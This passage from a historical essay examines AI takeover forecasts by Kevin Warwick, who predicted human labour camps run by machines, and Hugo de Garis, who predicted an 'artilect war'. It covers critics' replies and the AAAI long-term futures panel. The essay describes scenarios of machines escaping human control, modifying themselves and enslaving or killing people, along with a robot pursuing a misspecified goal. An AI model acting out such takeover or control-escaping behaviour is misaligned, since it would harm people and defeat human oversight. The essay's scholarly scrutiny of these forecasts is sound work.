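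The revised edition of the book, also from 1998, has a chapter called "In The Year 2050". Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages from it into an online discussion of Warwick. In them, machines keep human labourers in barely heated camps, castrate them, and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start work at age 12 and are usually worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send them to the incinerator. Andrew described the chapter as a worst case, but the passages are written matter-of-factly in the present tense, and the last one presents all this as simply the picture of the world in 2050.

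In October 1999 Warwick told the online magazine Salon that computer brains would be at least roughly as powerful as human ones in 20 to 30 years (*Professor cyborg*). Simon Colton criticised him in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000), written on behalf of the committee that ran the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (SSAISB), Britain's largest and oldest AI society. Colton said Warwick had often claimed that the children of the day would, in their 50s, be the slaves of robots.

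| Where the date comes from | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick's article, March 1997 | Machines as intelligent as humans | None |
| Warwick's talk, April 1998, as Spudboy100 reposted it | Computing power far beyond the brain's | By 2018 |
| The same talk | Humans enslaved | Within the lifetime of the audience's children |
| Warwick's revised book, 1998, as Fehlinger copied it | Human labour camps | 2050 |
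| Warwick's interview with Salon, October 1999 | Computer brains roughly equal to human ones or more powerful | 2019 to 2029 |
| Colton, December 2000 | Today's children enslaved | In their 50s |

A child of ten in 2000 would be in their 50s from 2040 to 2049, so the society's date closely matches Warwick's own, and the society did not attribute to him a forecast he had never made. His hardware forecast for 2018 was safe, at least by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

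Warwick's forecast that machines would enslave humans is a dramatic prediction in the sense used here. He described camps, feeding breaks and incinerators in a future he had no means of foreseeing. He presented this account to the general public, and the argument he based it on gave the machines no adequate motive for enslaving people.

### Research and publicity at Reading

Warwick had an unusual background for a British professor. He left school at 16 for an apprenticeship in telephone exchanges and learned A-level physics from a library book during his breaks. He then earned a first-class degree at Aston University and a doctorate at Imperial College London on using computers to control machinery. When he arrived at Reading in 1988 as professor and head of cybernetics, the department had about seven academics and too few students, according to *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019), a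 long interview for the Archives of IT. Warwick said that he had to make the course more interesting and bring in research income, which gave him good reasons to welcome reporters.

Warwick was also a productive researcher, with more than 300 papers by December 2000, according to a Times Higher Education profile. At Newcastle in the early 1980s, he helped win a large European grant for a robot that could inspect a pot of mixed parts, choose one and pick it up. Andrew praised the Reading group's "very good and ingenious work" to help disabled people, which took up much less of the book than the robots did.

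The best known of these robots were the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled machines that navigated by ultrasound. They learned to avoid obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one, and in later versions exchanged simple signals. In one demonstration, a robot at Reading learned to move around a pen and then trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. The *Guinness Book of World Records* listed this as a first, and Warwick told Salon, laughing, that he had no idea why. He did think the demonstration was important because, in his view, it proved that robots can learn and so are not limited to what they were programmed to do. Wiener had made the same point with a checkers program in 1960. Andrew thought there was a good case for building physical robots rather than simulating them. Both he and Warwick acknowledged the enormous gulf between the Dwarfs and any machine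 that might challenge humanity.

Warwick's department already had a system that tracked people around its building, for instance by smartcard, and his group wondered whether the electronics could go inside a person. In August 1998 Warwick's family doctor implanted a glass capsule about two and a half centimetres long under the skin of his left arm. Doors opened for him, lights came on and a computer said "Hello, Professor Warwick" when he came in. The group chose the arm because he could wave it if the sensors missed him. The doctor took the capsule out after nine or ten days.

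The capsule got far more attention than anything else the group did. Warwick recalled that they were also working on an AI system that mixed pop music, and that almost nobody cared, though he had expected people to be interested in whether machines can be creative. Critics talked about his publicity machine, but he said it consisted of his 16-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and was sending photocopied notes to newspapers. Some of the coverage was unfriendly. Salon quotes *The Guardian* calling the implant "a stunt in cybernetics" and the Glasgow *Herald* referring to a "publicity-hungry scientist". The Register, a technology news site that regularly ridiculed him, called him "Captain Cyborg", a nickname that stuck for the rest of his career.

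Warwick connected his implant to the machine takeover he had forecast, arguing that humans could keep up with intelligent machines only by joining with them. He told Salon that he was doing the work "with a view to maybe save the world". In *Cyborg 1.0*, published in *Wired*, Warwick (2000) declared that being born human was an accident of fate that people have the power to change. Whatever he believed, the forecast now also advertised his research, because his implants seemed more urgent the worse the coming slavery sounded. The capsule he had implanted could open doors, but it had very little to do with the predicted slavery or with preventing it.

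A second operation, in 2002, was a more serious experiment. Surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into the nerves of Warwick's forearm. From Columbia University in New York, he used his nerve signals to close a robot hand in Reading, and pulses sent back to his arm let him sense how hard it was gripping. His wife Irena had electrodes too, and when she closed her hand he received a pulse. Researchers have since used the same type of implant to help a few paralysed people control a cursor or a robot hand. Opinion of him was still divided. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who had followed his work, told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that she had met people fascinated by it and engineers who did not consider it real science.

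### The invitation to lecture to children

The Royal Institution asked Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for 2000, titled "The Rise of the Robots". The physicist Michael Faraday had started the lectures in 1825 to explain science to young people, and by 2000 they were a national television event.

Complaints arrived months before Warwick spoke. The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* (2000) printed the standard reply that Susan Greenfield, the neuroscientist who ran the Royal Institution, was sending to objectors. She said that the letters had caused her great concern and that she could not reverse the invitation. She added that lecturers often spoke outside their own field, as she had.

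The same article contains a rare first-hand account of professional harm, from a 1997 graduate of Warwick's department whom The Register did not name. The graduate described a job interview with somebody who had read several of Warwick's books and was convinced that a degree in cybernetics belonged to "the realms of fiction". The graduate's knowledge of control theory and electronics made no difference. The graduate planned to remove the word "Cybernetics" from their CV, and wrote of former students "who carry his stigmata".

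If the story is true, it is a clear case of stigma, because the interviewer held Warwick's reputation against somebody whose work was sound. But the letter was anonymous, and its writer sent it to a site that had campaigned against Warwick for a year. The person harmed was also a cybernetics graduate who was not studying machine takeover.

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. They shared Warwick's enthusiasm for human enhancement, but some worried that he would damage their own reputations. Russell (2000), in *Robotics and Bad Press*, told a transhumanist mailing list that "inane stunts" by people such as Warwick were beginning to threaten the movement. Others liked him. A year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, had written that he would not fear superhuman intelligence if all of humanity met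 it with Warwick's enthusiasm. Fehlinger replied in the same discussion by bringing up the labour camps.

### The society's article

Colton's article appeared on 21 December 2000, after Warwick had given the first lecture and five days before Channel 4 was due to broadcast it. Colton began by complaining that AI researchers could not win. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician who had been horrified by Moravec's book, said that computers would never be intelligent, while Warwick said that they would soon be intelligent enough to take over the world. Colton called both men "computologers" because they used computer science to predict the future, as astrologers use astronomy.

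Pairing Penrose with Warwick is odd if the committee objected to alarm about AI, because Penrose did not expect machines to become intelligent, let alone to rule anybody. Both men made confident public statements about the ultimate prospects of AI, and the public listened to them more than to the people doing the research. The society would apparently have resented a prophet of any kind. The word also avoids an argument, since one can dismiss an astrologer without checking the horoscope. Penrose had published long arguments that a critic could examine, and Warwick's had the specific weaknesses that Andrew and Whitby and Oliver identified. Colton discussed none of this. He compared the takeover story to *War of the Worlds* and *Terminator* and asked how "the truth" could compete with such hyperbole, but gave no reason to think the story false.

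He argued that unless Warwick planned to walk around naked, a badge on his shirt would have done the same job as the implant, and that presenting the capsule as an experiment trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. The first point is hard to answer, because Warwick's own building could already track people by smartcard. This is ordinary criticism that any scientist should expect.

Colton added that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, and that he was therefore no spokesman for the subject. Most probably did not share his prediction about labour camps, but the committee cited no survey. Andrew had guessed the year before that most people in AI and computing would be "generally sympathetic" to Warwick's approach. A researcher could easily have agreed with both Andrew and the committee, because Andrew meant Warwick's general view of machine intelligence and himself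 thought that Warwick was "jumping the gun" about an imminent takeover. The newspaper made the disagreement sound wider than it was. Colton wrote that Warwick's opinions were "in many respects far removed" from the majority view, but the accompanying news story quoted the society as saying that they were "so far removed" from it.

The article then describes how AI researchers were responding to the computologers. To counter Penrose, they were trying to reclaim words such as "creativity" and "understanding", and the society was organising a conference on the subject. To discourage people like Warwick, Colton wrote, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI". Researchers worked instead on programs that proved theorems, harmonised melodies, found protein structures and beat chess grandmasters.

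That sentence is direct evidence that Warwick's publicity affected what some AI researchers were prepared to say in public. It is better evidence than a recollection because the officers of a professional society wrote it at the time, under the society's name, about their own conduct, and gave someone who made dramatic predictions as their reason.

Colton recorded only a narrow effect, though. He described a refusal to make predictions, but did not mention anybody who had dropped research on the dangers of AI or suffered for pursuing it. He was writing for a committee and could not bind the society's members. The silence about the future also went back to the early 1970s, when Warwick was working in telephone exchanges, so Warwick may only have given the committee a new reason for an old habit. Refusing to make predictions was also a strange way to discourage him, because journalists who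 wanted a forecast would have to ask somebody other than the experts who refused.

The committee was not entirely consistent either. Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reports that it was considering a conference called "robots won't rule", which sounds a lot like a long-term prediction. Earlier that year the society's convention had included a symposium on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights", so its members were not avoiding big questions about the future of machines. Colton himself wrote that debate about the technological future was important, and that the last thing the committee wanted was to silence Warwick.

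Whitby and Oliver had shown that spring how AI researchers could publicly disagree with Warwick without making prophecies. They asked what would give machines the motive, means and opportunity for a takeover, and they recommended failsafe mechanisms and human control of final decisions. They added, a little mischievously, that an implant like Warwick's was one of the best ways to make sure that technology is always with you. They gave this advice in a section of their paper titled *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, which they ended by congratulating Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on starting a public debate and suggesting that it was time for "a little more reason".

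### Warwick's defenders

Warwick dismissed the protest. He told Times Higher Education that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, called him a respected academic and a good communicator. Winter said the institution had received 28 complaints, several of them remarkably similar, and that a certain sector of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin". Warwick later remembered one group at the University of Sussex as a persistent source of trouble. Committee members had discussed reporting the Royal Institution to the advertising regulator for describing him as an AI expert, but decided against it.

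The lectures seem to have been much tamer than the book. In *The race to control the robot*, an article for schoolteachers that September, Warwick (2000) asked whether humans could stay in control of robots more intelligent than themselves, and left the question open. He wrote that children who learned about robots would "control what happens to us all", which is hardly compatible with inevitable slavery. In *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, Windfall Films summarises the television series and also asks whether humans are being left behind, without saying that they are. Ralph Rayner, who had taken his youngest son to every lecture, wrote to the newspaper in January 2001 that the lectures were balanced and thought-provoking. He thought it sad that academics seemed to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience.

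Colton had expected something like this, since he wrote that Warwick probably would not frighten the children with talk of slavery. The committee objected mainly to the standing the lectures would give Warwick. A professional society can reasonably care about that, particularly when the audience is too young to discount what a professor says. But because the protest was about Warwick's reputation, even good lectures would not have answered it.

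The journalist Sian Griffiths took a more balanced view in *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Warwick's next book, *QI*. She wrote that the takeover argument sounded "supremely silly" when put baldly, but thought he made a lot of sense on the weaknesses of IQ tests. She suggested that his vocational route into university life had left him with something to prove, which might be why he pushed his arguments to sensational extremes. In her opinion, he had hurt his standing with cautious colleagues but had done a great deal to explain science to the public.

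Warwick's publishers continued to promote his expertise, which the society disputed. The University of Illinois Press advertised *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 2004) as containing "dystopian warnings" from "a leading expert on robotics".

### The 2014 Turing test and after

Warwick was in a similar dispute in 2014. He had been running a series of Turing tests, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He announced at the Royal Society in London that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

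To pass Warwick's test, the machine had to fool 30% of the judges. The figure comes from Turing's 1950 paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He did not say that doing this would show that a machine could think. Some critics also reasonably objected to the character, because judges will forgive a foreign child for odd English and gaps in knowledge that would give an adult away. Warwick replied that every human has a character, and that Turing had favoured giving the machine one.

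When Abram asked him about it in 2019, Warwick said that the program had "just about" passed the Turing test, which he called a nice test of conversation but nothing more. He did not think that machines had reached human-level intelligence. These claims are much more modest than a headline about the first machine to pass the Turing test would suggest, and Warwick had enough experience with headlines to know that.

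Warwick's fears in 2019 were much the same as in 1997. He hoped that people would link their brains to computers and to one another and communicate by thought. Otherwise, he said, AI might act against humans in "some sort of terminator scenario", in which people defer to a network they can no longer switch off and lose first control and then their lives. He acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction. He also suggested that a machine which caused no problems could not really be intelligent, so his argument still had some of the circularity that Andrew had noticed.

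But he also had a better argument. A fairly simple military machine that learns from experience might learn to misidentify its enemies, even if it is not superintelligent and has no wish to enslave anybody. He had seen a harmless example at Reading, when students built a robot to run a half-marathon by following an infrared transmitter on his back. The day of the race was sunny, and the sun emits a lot of infrared. The robot followed Warwick for a while, then shot off towards the sun and crashed into the kerb. In 2000 he told teachers this story as a joke about the first robot with an athletic injury. When he told it again in 2019, he explained that the robot had been trying to do what they had set it to do, which was not what they really wanted.

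## Hugo de Garis and the artilect war, 1996 to 2010

Warwick expected machines to enslave people, while Hugo de Garis, an Australian trained in theoretical physics, expected people to kill one another over whether to build such machines. De Garis was trying to build one himself. From 1993 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, Japan, on an artificial brain that was to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He called the project CAM-Brain, after the "cellular automata machines" that would run it.

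### Evolving a brain in hardware

The project grew out of his doctoral work in Brussels, as he explained in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996). He had evolved small neural networks to control LIZZY, a simulated four-legged creature that could walk, turn, peck at food and mate. Almost every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added slowed LIZZY down on his Macintosh. He wanted a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours, which required much faster hardware.

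A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. De Garis built artificial nerve fibres from these cells. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000), a report written in December 1998, describes how the system evolved a circuit, or "module", of up to about 1,000 neurons.

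1. The machine gives each of the 13,824 cells in a cube a growth instruction, such as "grow straight", "turn left" or "split", and places neurons at random points. The instructions together make up the module's "chromosome".
2. Each neuron sends out growth signals. The cells they reach turn into nerve fibre and pass the signals on as their instructions direct, until branching fibres connect the neurons.
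3. The machine feeds test signals into the finished circuit and scores how closely the output matches what the engineer asked for.
4. It keeps the best circuits from a population of 30 to 100, mixes and mutates their chromosomes, and repeats the cycle for 200 to 600 generations.

An older machine from MIT took up to 69 minutes to evolve one module, so the 10,000 modules of an insect-like brain would have taken about 500 days. Korkin's company, Genobyte, was building a replacement in Colorado from 72 chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The team expected the new machine to evolve a module in about a second.

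The modules the team could show by then came from software simulations and did simple things. One fired when exactly one of its two inputs was on. Another stayed silent for 30 ticks of a clock, fired for 20 and fell silent again. The team thought it quite an achievement that they had evolved a circuit that fired much more often when a line moved down a grid of 144 inputs than when 12 inputs fired at random. They named it after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for finding cells in cats' brains that detect moving lines. The comparison is generous, because a circuit that responded to any row of neighbouring inputs, moving or not, might have passed the same test.

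The target of a billion neurons depended on an extrapolation. In the 1996 paper, de Garis calculated that ten of the MIT machines would need nearly five months to evolve a million neurons. He then assumed that the density and speed of electronics would each double every two years. Each would grow 16-fold in eight years, making the machines 256 times faster. Evolving a million neurons would then take 13.6 hours and a billion about 19 months, or two months with 100 machines instead of ten. But he was writing in December 1995, only about six years before the end of 2001. In six years each would grow 8-fold, making the machines 8 × 8 = 64 times faster, so his estimates for 2001 should have been four times as long.

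He acknowledged that these figures left out the time people would need to think, which was a large omission. The machine could evolve a module to do a specified job, but people had to specify each job and design a brain in which tens of thousands of modules would work together. De Garis and his colleagues allowed half an hour of thought per module, so a brain of 32,000 modules would take four engineers two years. They expected the overall design to be harder still. In a February 2000 email that Fehlinger forwarded to a mailing list, de Garis wrote that the new machine had only just started working. He had no experience yet of putting many modules together, and he expected the problem to give him headaches.

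### From Kyoto to Xiamen

While the machine was still in development, de Garis wrote in the abstract for a George Mason University seminar, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, that his group had already made circuits containing 10 million neurons and expected to reach a billion on time. By December 1998 the team was promising 40 million at most, though it added that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". De Garis and Korkin (2002), in *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, gave the capacity as up to 75 million neurons, or 7.5% of the original target. That was the largest brain the machine could hold in memory, and the paper's abstract described the first such brain as still to be built, starting in 2001.

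Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels that de Garis had joined in 2000, was to be the builder. It went bankrupt in 2001, the year for which he had promised the billion neurons. He moved to Utah State University as an associate professor and then, in 2006, to Wuhan University in China. In 2008 he was at Xiamen University with a grant of 3 million yuan and a new four-year plan. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) describes the plan. He retired in 2010, before the four years were over.

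| Date of the plan | Size of the brain | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1996 | 1 billion neurons | 2001 |
| December 1998 | At most 40 million neurons | 1999 |
| 2002 paper | Up to 75 million neurons | Work to start in 2001 |
| 2008 | 15,000 modules | Four years from early 2008 |

De Garis's CAM-Brain project resembled the earlier promises that had hurt AI, because it was optimistic, had a deadline and had failed by 2002. Nobody can check his forecast of a war until late in this century. A researcher who thought poorly of him in 2005 might therefore have been reacting to the failed project rather than the forecast, so de Garis's case is a poor test of whether warnings of catastrophe damaged the subject's credibility.

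### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis had developed his idea of an artilect war before he had a laboratory in which to build artificial brains. In summer 1989, *AI Magazine*, the journal of the main American AI society, ran his article on the "artilect" as its cover story. The word, short for "artificial intellect", means a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay he wrote the same year for a philosophy journal, already includes the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and their opponents, whom he then called "Terras".

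In the essay, de Garis argued that an artilect's makers might lose control of it because it would experiment on its own design. They could not predict the results, since that would take a greater intellect than theirs. Any sympathy for people they had built in might disappear as the machine changed itself. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey humans, were useless for a machine that makes random changes to itself.

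De Garis accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that remained totally obedient, but he said these did not count as artilects, so humans lose control of artilects by definition. That does not explain why anybody would build an artilect if they could have an obedient intelligent machine instead, and he needed to explain this before he could predict a war about artilects.

De Garis told the full story in a book, *The Artilect War* (2005), and condensed it in a paper of the same title for a conference on artificial general intelligence (de Garis, 2008). In his account, the war comes about in five steps.

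1. Companies sell robots with artificial brains that get cleverer every year, until theirs is the largest industry in the world.
2. People begin to ask how clever the machines should become, and they divide into camps. Cosmists regard building artilects as human destiny and almost as a religion. Terrans fear that artilects would treat people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.
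3. The camps form political parties, and the argument turns violent. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies and saboteurs burn robot factories.
4. The Terrans realise that they can win only while artilects are still weak or do not yet exist. They seize control of a world government, which de Garis thought likely to exist by the middle of the century, and start to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs.
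5. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, so they strike back. With the weapons of the late 21st century, the two sides kill billions of people.

In the war de Garis forecast, humans do all the killing. He told Bruno Bayley, who interviewed him for *Vice*, that he rejected the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines were really smart. He did think that artilects might exterminate humanity later, perhaps without noticing, much as he killed bacteria when he walked across a carpet. In his forecast, the Terrans go to war to prevent this. Readers easily lost the distinction between the war and the later danger. A student project at Stanford University from the mid-2000s summarised his forecast as artilects taking over and potentially wiping humans out, and did not mention the war.

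In the fourth step of the argument, a side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to attack early, and the other side, knowing this, has a reason to arm. But the Terrans in the paper have already captured a world government, so they could close the laboratories and inspect the chip factories. De Garis did not explain why they would kill millions of people instead. In 1989 he had himself considered milder measures, including a worldwide moratorium and moving the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects at their own risk.

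De Garis sided with the Cosmists in his book. The 2008 paper describes him as "highly ambivalent", like most of his listeners, but he told Bayley that it would be "tragic for humanity to freeze our development at the puny present level". He was therefore warning people about a project that he thought they should carry out despite the risk.

The paper is also inconsistent about how certain the war is. In the abstract, the war "will kill not millions but billions". Later the dispute "may lead" to such a war, and later still the war is "likely", with no explanation for the change. The prediction is dramatic in the sense used here because it describes a coup, assassinations and arson, decades ahead and in a political system that did not exist.

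### Switching speed and intelligence

The paper's introduction promises a proof that artilects will surpass people in mental capacity by a factor of trillions of trillions. The proof compares two rates.

*brain = 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second*

*handheld artilect = 10²⁴ atoms storing one bit each × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ bits per second*

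De Garis put the second figure at roughly 10⁴⁰, which gave a ratio of 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. His own inputs give 10³⁹ and a ratio of 10²³, but a factor of ten makes little difference to numbers this large. He also estimated that an artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits per second.

His assumptions about the hardware matter more. He assumed that transistors would keep shrinking until devices stored one bit per atom by about 2020, and no handheld device came near that. He also assumed that all the atoms would switch at once, a quadrillion times a second. He knew that ordinary circuits would explode from the heat, so he proposed reversible computing, which in principle avoids the heat by never erasing information. It would have to work almost perfectly, because erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that erased 10³⁹ bits per second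 would therefore give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the earth.

Even if somebody could build this device, the calculation would show only how fast it switches. A machine that flipped bits at random at the same rate would get the same score. De Garis acknowledged in the paper that the best supercomputers of the day were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits per second and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He wrote that the artilect could be godlike "if" it can be made intelligent, using principles from neuroscience, but the ratio does not show that it can be. Moravec's hardware forecasts have the same gap.

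### Three wars and a show of hands

De Garis took his predicted death toll from a graph of three earlier wars. The graph shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, then climbs to billions in the late 21st century. The extrapolation itself is sound, since a steady exponential rise from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 would reach nearly 7 billion by 2080.

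But three wars are very few to base a trend on, and he chose which ones to include. The Taiping civil war in China killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, as many as his figure for the First World War, and including it makes the rise look much less steady. The graph also stops in 1945, and the next sixty years brought no war on the scale of the Second World War. De Garis called the result the characteristic death toll of any major war in the late 21st century. The graph therefore estimates how deadly a major war might be at that time, but gives no reason to expect one over artilects.

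De Garis based his claim that people were deeply divided on votes by his audiences. At the end of his talks he usually asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out, and the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60. He did not report the dates or the number of voters, and the voters had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard his account of it.

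Even a proper survey with the same result would not have shown that war was likely, because electorates often split evenly without violence. De Garis concluded that an even split would make the war "all the more divisive and bitter", but he reported in the same passage that most people in the room felt torn. People who are both awed and horrified by the same prospect are unlikely to kill for either side.

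### Arms races and circuits nobody understands

Parts of de Garis's argument are much better than his war scenario. In his 1990 essay, he expected that military powers would refuse to stop developing artilects in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and that this pressure might keep the work funded until it was too late. By 2008 he was applying the argument to China and the United States. He thought China would overtake the United States, and that neither defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent machines. Vinge had made the same point about competition in 1993. The argument holds even without godlike machines or a war, because competition can discourage caution about much more ordinary systems.

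De Garis's other good point, that an evolved machine may be too complex for anyone to predict, came from his own laboratory work. After evolving the line detector, he and his colleagues wrote that they had "no idea" how the circuit worked. They considered this a fair trade, since evolution could produce "superior engineering, but inferior science", and they expected that with millions of modules hardly anybody would care how a particular one worked. In the 2008 paper, this lack of understanding is one of the Terrans' reasons for alarm.

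The step from one to the other is less direct than he made it seem. Engineers can often rely on a device they do not understand, as long as they use it under the conditions in which they tested it. The line detector had received two kinds of input, and nobody knew how it would behave on a third. That hardly matters in a kitten robot, but it would matter a great deal in a system that acts in the world on a large scale and meets situations its makers never tried. Developers of today's neural networks have a similar problem, although they use a different training method and very different hardware.

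De Garis also gave the Terrans a moral argument that does not depend on a forecast of war. If Cosmists build something that might kill everybody, they risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. He appealed to philosophers in 1989 and again in 2008 to take up such questions, and complained the second time that most had not heard of the issue.

### Kittens, skulls and the press

The ATR team sought press coverage, at least for its robot kitten. De Garis and colleagues said they chose a cute, life-sized robot cat, "Robokoneko", because it would attract a lot of media attention, which would improve their chances of finding money after 2001. They also said observers would not need a PhD to see that it was doing something interesting. De Garis told the press almost the same thing in Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), which also includes a description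 of the machine as a "neuronal Frankenstein".

De Garis's prediction of an artilect war also drew media attention. *Wired* published two articles about him in 1997, one titled "The Architect of Man's Demise". In 2000 he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad to be alive now, because he would die peacefully in his bed, but that he feared for his grandchildren, whom the war would probably destroy. Moss (2000), in *Hugo de Garis*, described a late-night satellite television documentary that showed the Bomb, human skulls and a devastated world, with de Garis looking serious next to his machine. De Garis said that people often asked whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and answered, "Yes, I think I am." The BBC programme *Human V2.0* later set him against Kurzweil, with Kurzweil as the optimist.

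Television producers chose the images of skulls, but de Garis himself brought up grandchildren and accepted the comparison to Frankenstein. Viewers would have learned very little from this about arms races or unpredictable circuits. Moss, who followed the subject closely enough to write about it to a mailing list, was disturbed by the comparison of intelligence with explosives.

Others in AI disagreed about de Garis. The 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* called him "notorious" for his view that machines would come to dominate, and said he was criticized particularly by "the more media-friendly members" of the AI research community. This is weak evidence, because anyone could edit Wikipedia. Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who later worked with him in China, praised his "fascinating, visionary scientific work" in a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*.

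His career shows little sign that the forecast harmed him. The 1996 paper ends by calling the long-term prospects of brain building terrifying, and the American AI society published it in a conference volume. Around the beginning of 1999 he was a guest of the supercomputing division at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, and the lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* described the kitten respectfully. His Chinese grant came after the book. But de Garis already had a doctorate, a laboratory and a machine that interested engineers, so his success in finding jobs can't show what a student with none of these would have risked by raising the same subject.

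After retiring he studied mathematics and physics and put his lectures on YouTube. When Danaylov (2012) interviewed him for *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he still expected the war to come in the second half of the century. He was also advising the makers of a Hollywood film about "species dominance", his name for the question of whether humans or artilects should rule. The film was due in 2013, and he believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014.

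## The American AI association's study of long-term futures, 2008 to 2009

The American AI society, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), put de Garis's artilect on the cover of its magazine in 1989 but did not study the prospect of superhuman machines until 2008. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the association had given "virtually no attention" to the social and ethical side of AI research before its members elected Eric Horvitz president in 2007. Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

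Horvitz gave two different explanations for his decision. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that the association would eventually have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who worried about intelligent machines. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he had been friendly with Good, who used to call many of his own ideas "partly baked". He said that people outside the field were now treating Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines like a Bible. Horvitz thought it would be useful to ask whether researchers could prevent a bad outcome, even one they considered crazy or improbable.

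Horvitz explained the study in 2009 as a response to public opinion, and later as a response to Good's argument. The subject was more respectable by 2015, so he may have remembered the argument as mattering more to him than it did. But evidence from 2009 suggests that he already took it seriously. The terms of reference that AAAI published for the study cite Good and Vinge, and they ask the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. In *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), a blogger guessed that John Markoff, the Times reporter, had found Good's idea on Wikipedia, but Markoff replied that he had learned of it from Horvitz.

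### Twenty-five researchers at Asilomar

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs, and nearly all were established computer scientists. Sebastian Thrun had led the Stanford team whose robot car won the 2005 desert race. Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng were prominent in machine learning. David Waltz, like Moravec, had published a forecast of human-level AI. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, came from the University of Sussex in England.

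Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally, had attended. They had just published a book on the subject, so they had a personal interest. Still, it was an odd gap in a study of how to control intelligent machines.

The members worked in three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe's group examined disruptive advances, mostly in the shorter term, and Waltz's considered ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and phone calls, the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

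Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with scientists who take responsibility for their work. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of moving genetic material between organisms. The biologists had already halted some experiments, and their meeting led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. Horvitz and Selman hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report.

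They added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists were in the middle of a moratorium and had to make urgent decisions about a fast-moving technique. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers were openly disappointed by the pace. Selman later gave two more differences in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk. The DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment dealt with much of that risk. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

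### The interim report

In an interim report published in August 2009, the chairs described the panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI and its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Some panelists may have disagreed, since the skepticism was only "overall", but the chairs reported no vote or probabilities.

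They did report a shared sense that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verification means establishing in advance what a system can and cannot do. Some panellists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, so that technical work could show how likely and dangerous each was.

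The group on control also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It said researchers should share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", explain the benefits of AI and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

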